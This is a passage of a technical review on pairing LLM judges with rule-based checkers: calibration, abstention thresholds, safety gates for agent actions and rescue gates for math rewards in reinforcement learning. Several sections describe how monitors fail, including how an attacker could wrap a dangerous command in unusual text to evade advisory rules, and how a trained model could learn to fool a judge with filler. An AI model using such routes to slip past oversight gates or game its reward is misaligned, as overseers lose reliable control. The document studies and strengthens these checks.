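An LLM judge's confidence can differ widely from its accuracy, and it can also be a poor guide to which verdicts are correct. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) found that GPT-4-turbo agreed with people on 72.4% of comparisons in one dataset, with an average gap of about 22 points between its confidence and its accuracy. Mistral-7B's confidence was slightly worse than chance at ranking its correct verdicts above its wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.457). The researchers then prompted each judge several times, each time with examples of a different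 annotator's preferences, and averaged the results. This cut GPT-4-turbo's gap to 9.5 points and raised Mistral-7B's AUROC to 0.632, which is still weak.

Thresholds also don't transfer well between judges. Yang found that Claude models worked with a loose threshold, while GPT-5.5 flagged so many ambiguous actions that it needed a tighter one. Developers should set the threshold again when they replace the judge or its provider updates it.

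### When to abstain

If the judge can pass an item to a person, the developer has to decide how uncertain it must be before doing so. Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970, says to choose whichever action has the lowest expected cost. Let $p$ be the probability that an action is harmless. Then the expected costs are:

- allowing it: $(1-p)\,C_{\text{FA}}$, where $C_{\text{FA}}$ is the cost of a false accept
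- blocking it: $p\,C_{\text{FR}}$, where $C_{\text{FR}}$ is the cost of a false reject
- sending it to a person: $C_{\text{review}}$, assuming that the person always decides correctly

Suppose a false accept carries a loss of 100, a false reject 5 and a review 1. Allowing has the lowest expected loss when $p$ is at least 0.99, blocking has the lowest when $p$ is at most 0.20, and a person should review everything in between. The cut-offs are asymmetric because a false accept carries 20 times the loss of a false reject.

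Chow's rule depends on calibration. If an overconfident judge assigns a probability of 0.99 when the true probability is 0.90, the gate allows an action with an expected loss of 10, compared with 1 for a review.

### Selective evaluation with guarantees

Jung and colleagues avoid relying on the judge's reported probabilities by setting the threshold from human labels. Their method keeps a verdict only above the threshold and limits how often the kept verdicts disagree with people. It works as follows:

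1. People label a calibration set, which contained 500 comparisons in the main experiments.
2. The developer chooses a maximum error rate $\alpha$, such as 10%, and an acceptable chance $\delta$ that the method fails to achieve it.
3. Starting with the strictest threshold, a program counts the judge's errors among the verdicts above it and calculates an upper confidence bound on the true error rate.
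4. The program loosens the threshold step by step, stops when the bound first exceeds $\alpha$, and uses the last threshold that passed.

The true error rate among the kept verdicts is then at most $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The upper bound matters because the observed error rate on a small calibration set can be low by luck. Jung and colleagues tested their method on comparisons from Chatbot Arena with a target of 85% agreement. It met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits and kept 63.2% of verdicts. Choosing GPT-4's threshold from the observed error rate alone kept a similar share but met the target in only 54.4% of splits.

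Strict targets require many labels. At $\delta$ = 10%, certifying an error rate below 1% takes at least 230 kept verdicts with no errors. With too few labels, the method may find no acceptable threshold and keep no verdicts.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) extends the idea to two stages. A judge first grades a factual answer from memory. If uncertain, it searches the web and grades the answer again, and it abstains if still uncertain. The paper's proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the basic algorithm tries many pairs and picks the one that keeps the most verdicts, which makes it more likely to choose a pair that did well only by chance. The paper also reports a stricter version that corrects for trying many pairs.

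A guarantee of this kind is narrower than it sounds in three ways:

- It limits the average error rate, which can be low even if the judge misses every attack, as long as attacks are rare. A safety gate needs a separate limit on the share of dangerous actions missed.
- It covers only the verdicts that the judge keeps. In an escalate-only gate, an item on which the judge is uncertain keeps the rule's verdict, along with the rule's chance of being wrong.
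- It refers to the labels in the calibration set. Badshah and colleagues label answers automatically, with methods that include exact string matching, so a guarantee based on those labels inherits their mistakes.

### When the calibration data stop resembling the inputs

These guarantees also assume that the calibration items and the later inputs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical properties.

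A modest difference between the calibration and test data may do little harm. Jung and colleagues split Chatbot Arena so that no model appeared in both sets, and their method still met its target more than 90% of the time. But the users and the kinds of request in both sets came from the same site.

Larger differences can break the guarantee. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied language models that choose from a list of options, as a judge or a program that sorts customer requests might. They certified thresholds for a 10% error rate and tested them on nine kinds of shifted data, with three training runs each. When the confidence score was the probability of the chosen option, the smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, exceeded the 10% target in 15 of the 27 tests. A score trained on several signs of uncertainty reduced this to 5. The larger model, Qwen3-4B, exceeded the target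 in 5 tests with the first score and 3 with the second.

On bank-customer requests and financial news, the smaller model was wrong on 30–60% of the decisions it was most confident about (the top 5%), so no confidence threshold could have made it reliable on that data.

Adversarial inputs can also get past a gate that relies on a judge's confidence. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) recommends accepting Jev's verdict when its confidence is high and using a stronger judge otherwise, with a threshold based on about 100 local labels. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Jev's accuracy rose from 47.7% at its lowest confidence to 99.1% at its highest. But on comparisons in which the wrong answer was elaborately written, Jev was right 74.8% of the time and GPT-6 94.6%. Jev's confidence did not reliably identify its mistakes on these comparisons, so a gate would accept the high-confidence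 ones without escalating them.

### What a gate costs

If running the rule costs $C_R$ per item and a call to the judge costs $C_J$, the average cost per item is

$$C_R + s\,C_J,$$

where $s$ is the share of items sent to the judge. The rule usually costs almost nothing, so $s$ determines most of the bill.

For a rescue gate, $s$ is the share of answers that the rule rejects. With the rule from the earlier example, the gate sends 19% of answers to the judge when 90% are correct, and 89% when 10% are correct. A rescue gate therefore calls the judge most often on hard questions, which also have the most wrong answers for the judge to accept by mistake.

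With an escalate-only gate, by contrast, the judge has to read nearly everything if 99% of an agent's actions are harmless and the rule passes nearly all of them. A developer can exempt some kinds of action from the judge, but then nothing corrects the rule's misses among those actions.

Reported savings depend on what the combination is compared with. *JEV-as-a-Judge* reports that its combination matched GPT-6's accuracy at 41% of the cost. Jung and colleagues report savings of up to 40% compared with running GPT-4 the same number of times. Compared with a single GPT-4 call, their combination cost 2.8 times as much with five simulated annotators and 0.66 times as much with one. A judge can also add time, as in Huang and colleagues' rescue gate, where it increased training time by 25.7%.

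### Switching between designs

Each gate has a different weakness, so a system could use one design on familiar inputs and another on unfamiliar ones, as Yang recommends. In Yang's version, the rules determine the outcome for familiar actions and the judge may only escalate, while the judge leads on unfamiliar actions and the rules are advisory.

The system first has to detect whether an input is familiar, which is difficult in real use because actions arrive one at a time without a label. In Yang's tests, the answer was known in advance because each collection was entirely familiar or entirely unfamiliar.

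Errors in detecting unfamiliar actions can easily cancel the benefit of letting the judge lead on them. On the unfamiliar collection, letting the judge lead gained about 7 points over the escalate-only gate. On the familiar collection of 630, Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone was 8.6 points less accurate than the same model in an escalate-only gate. If 10% of actions are unfamiliar and the detector recognises 80% of them, letting the judge lead on those gains 0.1 × 0.8 × 7 = 0.56 points overall. If the detector also mistakes more than about 7% of familiar actions for unfamiliar ones, the loss on those exceeds the gain. This assumes that the misclassified actions are typical of their kind.

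Saeed and colleagues built a detector that measured how far each input was from known examples, using the model's internal representation of the text. Applying the stricter of two thresholds to inputs far from every known group made almost no difference to how often the error rate exceeded its target. Some distant inputs were easy and some nearby ones were hard, and distance alone was nearly useless for predicting mistakes, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.50 for the two models.

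The detector also could not detect changes outside the text it measured. Adding a misleading near-duplicate of an existing option lowered the untuned smaller model's accuracy from 73.3% to 59.3%, but the detector classified those inputs as familiar because only the list of options had changed. In one run, the ordinary threshold still kept the error rate on such inputs below 10%.

Applying the stricter threshold to every input, without a detector, worked better. At the 10% target, it reduced the number of tests over the limit from 4 to 3 for the smaller model and from 6 to 2 for the larger one. The larger model also answered fewer inputs, 52.7% instead of 60.1%. Saeed and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation on new data.

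It is easier to detect a change in a whole stream of inputs. Saeed and colleagues compared the mix of predicted answers in windows of 50 items with the usual mix, and detected 95–99% of changes in how common each answer was. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) also suggests monitoring for drift and recalibrating when it becomes too large. Developers can use such monitoring to notice that a threshold is out of date, but it is little help against a single dangerous action among thousands of ordinary ones.

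If the rules are only advisory on unfamiliar inputs, an attacker may also be able to get a well-known dangerous command past them by surrounding it with unusual text. The detector would then send the command to the judge, which might allow it even though the rules would have blocked it. A developer can prevent this by letting a small set of reliable rules block actions on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but those rules' false rejects would then remain on both.

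## Tests of gated hybrids

In May 2026, Yang tested the "strictest verdict wins" design on the first version of AgentTrust, with DeepSeek-V3 judging every action that the rules had not blocked. On the 630 familiar actions, the hybrid missed 0.3% of the dangerous ones, compared with 6.4% for the rules alone. But it flagged more of the harmless ones (4.8%, up from 2.1%), and the share of exactly correct verdicts fell from 95.4% to 90.5%.

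The June paper on the second version describes this earlier hybrid as a failure, with accuracy falling to 88.0% and flags on harmless actions rising from 2.3% to 9.0%. Those figures are correct but come from the 300 tuning actions, while the paper's best-known result for its own hybrid, 98.3%, comes from the 630. When both hybrids are compared on the same actions, accuracy rose from 88.0% with the first to 96.7% with the second on the 300, and from 90.5% to 98.3% on the 630.

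The second hybrid uses an escalate-only gate with a confidence threshold. The published percentages for the 630 actions correspond to these counts:

| Evaluator | Harmless flagged (of 188) | Dangerous missed (of 344) | Other wrong verdicts | Exact accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, May test | 4 | 22 | 3 | 95.4% |
| Rules + DeepSeek-V3, stricter verdict | 9 | 1 | 50 | 90.5% |
| Rules, June test | 4 | 21 | 4 | 95.4% |
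| Rules + Claude Sonnet 4.6, escalate-only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 98.3% |

"Other wrong verdicts" are any wrong verdict on an in-between action, and dangerous actions that the system sent to a person instead of blocking.

### Why the first hybrid lost accuracy

The counts don't support Yang's explanation for the drop in accuracy. Yang says both collections contain more harmless actions than dangerous ones, so the extra flags outweighed the dangers caught. But the 630 actions include 344 dangerous and only 188 harmless ones. The hybrid flagged 5 more harmless actions and missed 21 fewer dangerous ones, which should have raised accuracy.

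The loss came from the other wrong verdicts, which rose from 3 to 50. At most 24 of the 50 could have been dangerous actions sent to a person, so the hybrid gave the wrong verdict on at least 26 of the 98 in-between actions. The rules got at most 3 of the 98 wrong. In most of the hybrid's errors on in-between actions, the rules had probably returned the correct "warn" and DeepSeek-V3 had replaced it with "review" or "block".

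The first hybrid made 10 errors on the clearly harmless and clearly dangerous actions, and the second made 7. The first hybrid was therefore much better at separating harmless from dangerous actions than one would expect from its overall accuracy. Its unnecessary reviews and blocks still matter, because "review" stops the agent until a person responds, whereas "warn" lets the action run.

The median time per action also understates the delay in ordinary use. It was only 8.6 milliseconds across the 630 actions because more than half were dangerous and most of those never reached the judge. When the system called the judge, the average was about 1.6 seconds. Most actions in ordinary use are harmless, so nearly every action would have to wait for the judge.

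Yang also describes a pilot in which the judge saw only actions that the rules had marked "warn" or "review". The pilot reportedly kept about 80% of the reduction in missed dangers, with about 30% of the increase in flagged harmless actions. The second figure does not fit the description, because a harmless action marked "warn" or "review" already counts as flagged and a stricter verdict cannot add to the total. Either the pilot also sent other actions to the judge, or the figure measures something else.

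### What the confidence threshold contributed

In the June test, the gate corrected 18 verdicts overall, and the number of missed dangers also fell by 18. Three misses remained, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 2.5% for the true miss rate on actions like these. Because Yang had patched the rules for actions in this collection, both the rules and the hybrid would probably score lower on new actions of the same kind.

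This gate performed similarly with four different judges, scoring 98.3% with Sonnet, 98.1% with Claude Haiku 4.5, 97.9% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 97.5% with GPT-5.5. The highest and lowest scores differ by only five actions, so the test gives little reason to choose one judge over another. Haiku did almost as well as Sonnet in the gate, although it was nearly ten points less accurate when used alone.

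With Sonnet, the confidence threshold can have made very little difference to the number of harmless actions flagged, although Yang credits it with keeping that number steady. Sonnet alone flagged only 2 of the 188 harmless actions, so the hybrid, which flagged 4 with the threshold, would have flagged between 4 and 6 without it. Removing the threshold can only let more objections through, so the hybrid would have missed at most the same three dangerous actions that it missed with the threshold.

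The threshold mattered much more for GPT-5.5, which flagged 37 harmless actions when used alone. The hybrid with GPT-5.5 made only 16 errors in total, so the threshold must have suppressed at least 21 of those flags. Both calculations assume that each judge's verdicts were the same in the hybrid as when it was tested alone.

Besides the threshold, the two hybrids differ in their judge models and possibly in which verdicts the judge could change. Part of the June paper describes the judge as changing only "allow" verdicts, which would have left every correct "warn" unchanged. Running Sonnet in the same gate without a threshold would have isolated the threshold's effect.

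### How the thresholds were set

Yang set the thresholds by hand for each provider and, according to the June paper, did not use the 630 actions to do so.

Results on the tuning set only partly showed how often GPT-5.5 would flag harmless actions. It flagged 3.0% of them on that set, the same share as Sonnet, but 19.7% on the 630 test actions, compared with Sonnet's 1.1%. GPT-5.5 made more errors overall on the tuning set, which might have been enough to suggest a tighter threshold. But the paper's table of hybrid results gives the "best operating point" for each collection, so some selection took place after the results were known. Choosing the best of four judges can't have raised the reported scores much, because the judges scored so similarly. Choosing GPT-5.5's threshold on the test actions could have raised them much more.

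The money-laundering test in *AMLworld-Compact*, described in the previous section, is an extreme example of how test labels can inflate a hybrid's score. Its gate used the labels to choose which transfers the second model reviewed, and a program that always gave the same answer did just as well. Yang's gate does not have that fault, because a judge that always answered "block" with full confidence would catch every dangerous action but also stop all 188 harmless ones.

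### The same gate on unfamiliar actions

On the 189 unfamiliar actions, the escalate-only hybrid scored about 78% and Opus alone scored 85.2%, a gap of about 14 actions. Most of the gap comes from 13 harmless actions that the rules flagged and the judge could not clear, whereas Opus alone flagged one.

The judge-led design that Yang recommends for such inputs has a reported accuracy of 85.2%, with 1.7% of harmless actions flagged and 4.6% of dangerous actions missed. These scores are identical to those for Opus alone, so they provide no evidence that the rules' advice helped.

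The June paper gives no method for detecting unfamiliar inputs. A developer without one has to choose a single design for everything. Let $H_f$ and $H_u$ be the escalate-only hybrid's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar actions, and $J_f$ and $J_u$ the accuracy of the judge alone. The judge alone is more accurate overall when the share of unfamiliar actions exceeds

$$u^* = \frac{H_f - J_f}{(H_f - J_f) + (J_u - H_u)}.$$

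| Judge | $H_f$ | $J_f$ | $H_u$ | $J_u$ | Break-even share $u^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.9% | 91.0% | about 78% | 85.2% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.3% | 89.7% | about 78% | 84.1% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.5% | 76.2% | about 78% | 83.6% | 79% |

The June paper gives a single rounded figure of 78% without naming the judge, so the last two rows are based on the assumption that Sonnet and GPT-5.5 would do about as well in the hybrid as Opus. Opus alone would be more accurate than the hybrid only if more than about half of all actions were unfamiliar.

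This break-even applies only to exact verdicts. When false flags and misses are counted separately, Opus alone flags fewer harmless actions on both collections, and an escalate-only gate without a threshold can never miss more dangerous actions than its judge. Both results hold for any mix of familiar and unfamiliar actions. The choice therefore depends on how many extra false flags a developer would accept to prevent one miss.

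Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. At the measured rates, the errors would be:

| | Harmless actions flagged | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| All familiar, escalate-only with Opus | 211 | 1.5 |
| All familiar, Opus alone | 158 | 9.9 |
| All unfamiliar, escalate-only with Opus | at least 2,219 | at most 4.6 without a threshold |
| All unfamiliar, Opus alone | 171 | 4.6 |

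On familiar actions, the hybrid prevents about eight misses for 53 extra flags, which many developers would accept. On unfamiliar actions, it prevents at most five misses for more than 2,000 extra flags. These estimates are rough because Opus flagged only 3 harmless actions in one collection and 1 in the other.

### A hybrid that learns from its judge

The second version of AgentTrust also uses the judge's verdicts to improve over time. When the judge detects a danger with a recognisable signature, the system can turn that verdict into a new rule. For dangers that depend on intent, the system stores the verdict in a memory and retrieves similar past cases for reference before the judge decides.

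Yang tested the memory on the 98 unfamiliar actions in the "semantic slice". The percentages correspond to these counts:

| Past cases shown to the judge | Correct verdicts (of 98) |
|---|---|
| None | 69 (70%) |
| Cases with the true labels | 77 (79%) |
| Cases with a judge's own verdicts | 71 (72%) |
| Only cases on which two judges agreed | 82 (84%) |

Storing every verdict barely helped, because about 30% of the stored verdicts were wrong. On monitoring actions, accuracy fell from 81% to 78% as the judge repeated earlier mistakes. Requiring Sonnet and Opus to agree removed 38% of the cases, but 97% of the remaining verdicts were correct.

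The gain is less impressive when compared with using Opus alone. The published accuracies by category imply that Opus, without the memory, was right on 84 of the same 98 actions, and the system has to call Opus anyway to decide which cases to store. The memory may therefore have brought a less accurate judge up to Opus's level, which could save money later if that judge is cheaper to run.

It is also odd that the agreed cases helped more than cases with the true labels, because Yang describes the true-label result as the ceiling. The difference is five actions and could be chance, or the agreed cases might have been clearer examples. The reported rates are also consistent with a memory built from the same 98 actions, since 61 agreed cases would be 62% of 98, and 59 correct ones would be 97% of 61. If so, the test measures how well a judge does with examples from the collection it is judging,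 and the gain might be smaller for new kinds of action.

A simulation then combined the memory with the new rules. Over 30 streams of 1,500 actions, the share of actions that needed a judge fell from 50% to 44%, and accuracy on the actions that rules could not decide rose from 71% to 80%. Overall accuracy rose only from 84% to 85%. Yang reports that the system blocked no harmless actions among the 45,000, but the simulation reused verdicts measured earlier, so it could not reveal any kind of mistaken block that the original tests had missed.

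Yang acknowledges that the rules and the memory learn from the same judge, so one mistake could affect both. Under an escalate-only gate, a mistaken rule could turn one false alarm into a permanent false reject, which the judge would have no authority to reverse.

### Rescue gates for mathematical answers

The tests on mathematical answers use the opposite kind of gate, because rules for checking mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Huang and colleagues combined Math-Verify with each of ten judges and scored the combinations on the replies from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Average recall over four datasets was 92.9% for Math-Verify alone, about 96% with an untrained judge added, and 98.8% with general-verifier added.

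Huang and colleagues say that precision stayed above 98%. This is true of most combinations on three of the datasets, but on Skywork-OR1 precision ranged from 94.9% to 98.9%, and only the combination with xVerify-3B clearly exceeded 98%.

A gate can accept many more wrong answers with only a small fall in precision. The table, calculated from the published precision and recall, shows how many more replies each gate accepted than Math-Verify did, per 100 correct replies in the dataset.

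| Dataset | Untrained 1.5B judge: extra correct | Untrained 1.5B judge: extra wrong | general-verifier: extra correct | general-verifier: extra wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 2.5 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| DeepscaleR | 3.3 | 0.9 | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| ORZ-Math | 2.6 | 0.8 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 9.9 | 0.9 |

The untrained judge is the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that Huang and colleagues used in training. On Skywork-OR1, it accepted more wrong answers than correct ones among those the rule had rejected, so the gated hybrid was less accurate than the rule alone. The result in the previous section was slightly better, with just over half of these accepted answers being correct. Randomness in the judge's output may explain the difference.

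General-verifier did much better, especially on Skywork-OR1, where the rule had rejected the most correct answers. But these tests all used fixed replies, and general-verifier accepted many of the worthless replies in the earlier probe.

### TinyV and the 38% figure

*TinyV* is named after a small judge that rechecks answers rejected by a rule-based checker, Prime Verifier, and accepts those it judges correct. The paper is also the source of the earlier figure that over 38% of rejected answers were correct.

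To measure this, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B write four replies to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems. Prime Verifier rejected about 226,000 replies that had an answer in the expected format. Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B and Grok 3 mini, then reviewed these replies, and the researchers counted the roughly 87,000 (38.5%) that both models accepted as correct. A person checked 200 of the 87,000 and found one mistake. The true number of correct replies among those rejected is probably higher, since the count excludes correct answers that either model rejected.

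The paper's abstract wrongly presents the figure as a share of all the model's responses. The model gave four responses to each of 250,000 problems, or a million in total, so the 87,000 are less than 9% of them. The rule's false-reject rate was probably around 10%, if most of the remaining responses were correct and the rule accepted them.

The most common cause was ordinary language in the reply or the reference answer, followed by formatting and differences in notation. The problem also varied by source, and on questions from one collection of Chinese school mathematics, more than half of the rejected replies were correct.

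If these errors lead the rule to reject every reply to a question, GRPO learns nothing from that question. Early in training, Prime Verifier rejected every reply to about 50% of the questions, while the language models did so for only 35%. The rule's errors therefore made about 15% of the questions useless for training.

These rates may be higher than in ordinary training because the researchers chose questions with low pass rates, including some where only one of the four DeepSeek replies had passed. If they used Prime Verifier to measure those pass rates, the selection would favour questions whose answers it could not read.

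*TinyV* reports that adding the judge made training faster and raised pass rates by up to 10%. The 10% gain comes from a benchmark that the same researchers built from answers that are difficult to check, and a rescue gate should help most on such questions.

### Using the judge to estimate the rule's errors

Cai and colleagues send the same small judge a random sample of the rule's rejections and use its verdicts to estimate how often the rule rejects correct answers. The training algorithm then corrects for the estimated rate.

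Suppose the rule accepts 400 replies and rejects 600. The system sends 60 of the rejected replies to the judge, which marks 6 of them correct. This suggests about 60 of the 600 are correct. If every accepted reply is correct, the false-reject rate is 60 / (400 + 60), or about 13%. The judge reviews only a tenth of the rejections, so the method needs fewer judge calls than a full rescue gate.

In the simpler of the two corrections, each reply receives a weight that depends on the rule's verdict and the estimated false-reject rate $\hat\rho$:

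$$w_{\text{accepted}} = \hat\rho, \qquad w_{\text{rejected}} = \hat\rho - 1.$$

A positive weight makes a reply more likely in future and a negative weight makes it less likely. With $\hat\rho$ = 0.13, accepted replies receive 0.13 and rejected ones −0.87. A correct reply has an 87% chance of the first and a 13% chance of the second, so its average weight is

$$0.87 \times 0.13 + 0.13 \times (-0.87) = 0.$$

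Wrong replies have a negative average weight, so the model learns by making them less likely, which leaves more probability for correct ones. This correction does not require estimating how often the rule accepts wrong answers.

The design limits the harm from a judge that a model has learned to fool. If the judge begins to accept meaningless filler and marks 30 of the 60 sampled replies correct, the estimated false-reject rate rises to 43%, and rejected replies receive −0.57 instead of −0.87. Filler is still penalized, though less heavily, whereas a rescue gate would have passed it.

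However, the correction works only on average. Suppose a rule always accepts angles in radians and rejects the same angles in degrees. A correct reply then receives a reward of 0.13 in radians and −0.87 in degrees. The model still learns to avoid degrees, whereas a rescue gate with an accurate judge would have given the correct replies in degrees the full reward.

Cai and colleagues report that the corrections improved mathematical reasoning in models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, with both artificial and real checker errors. They found that the simpler correction was more stable when errors were frequent.

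### Grading within the rule's groups

HERO, the method proposed in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, combines a rule with a reward model, which gives each reply a numerical score for quality. The rule first divides the replies into those it accepts and those it rejects. The reward model then ranks the replies within each group, so it influences the reward but cannot overturn the rule.

Suppose rejected replies can receive a reward between 0 and 0.1, and accepted ones between 0.9 and 1. The reward model can score one accepted solution higher than another, but it cannot raise a rejected reply above an accepted one. This protects the rule's high precision. It also keeps most of the effect of a false reject, because a correct answer in an unexpected format can receive at most 0.1.

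The narrow range offers less protection when the rule rejects every reply to a question, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the effect of the narrow range. If one of eight rejected replies receives 0.1 and the others receive 0, that reply has an advantage of 2.47, the same as with a reward of 1. A reply that fools the reward model could therefore affect training on such questions as strongly as the only correct answer in a group, unless the algorithm gives those questions less weight.
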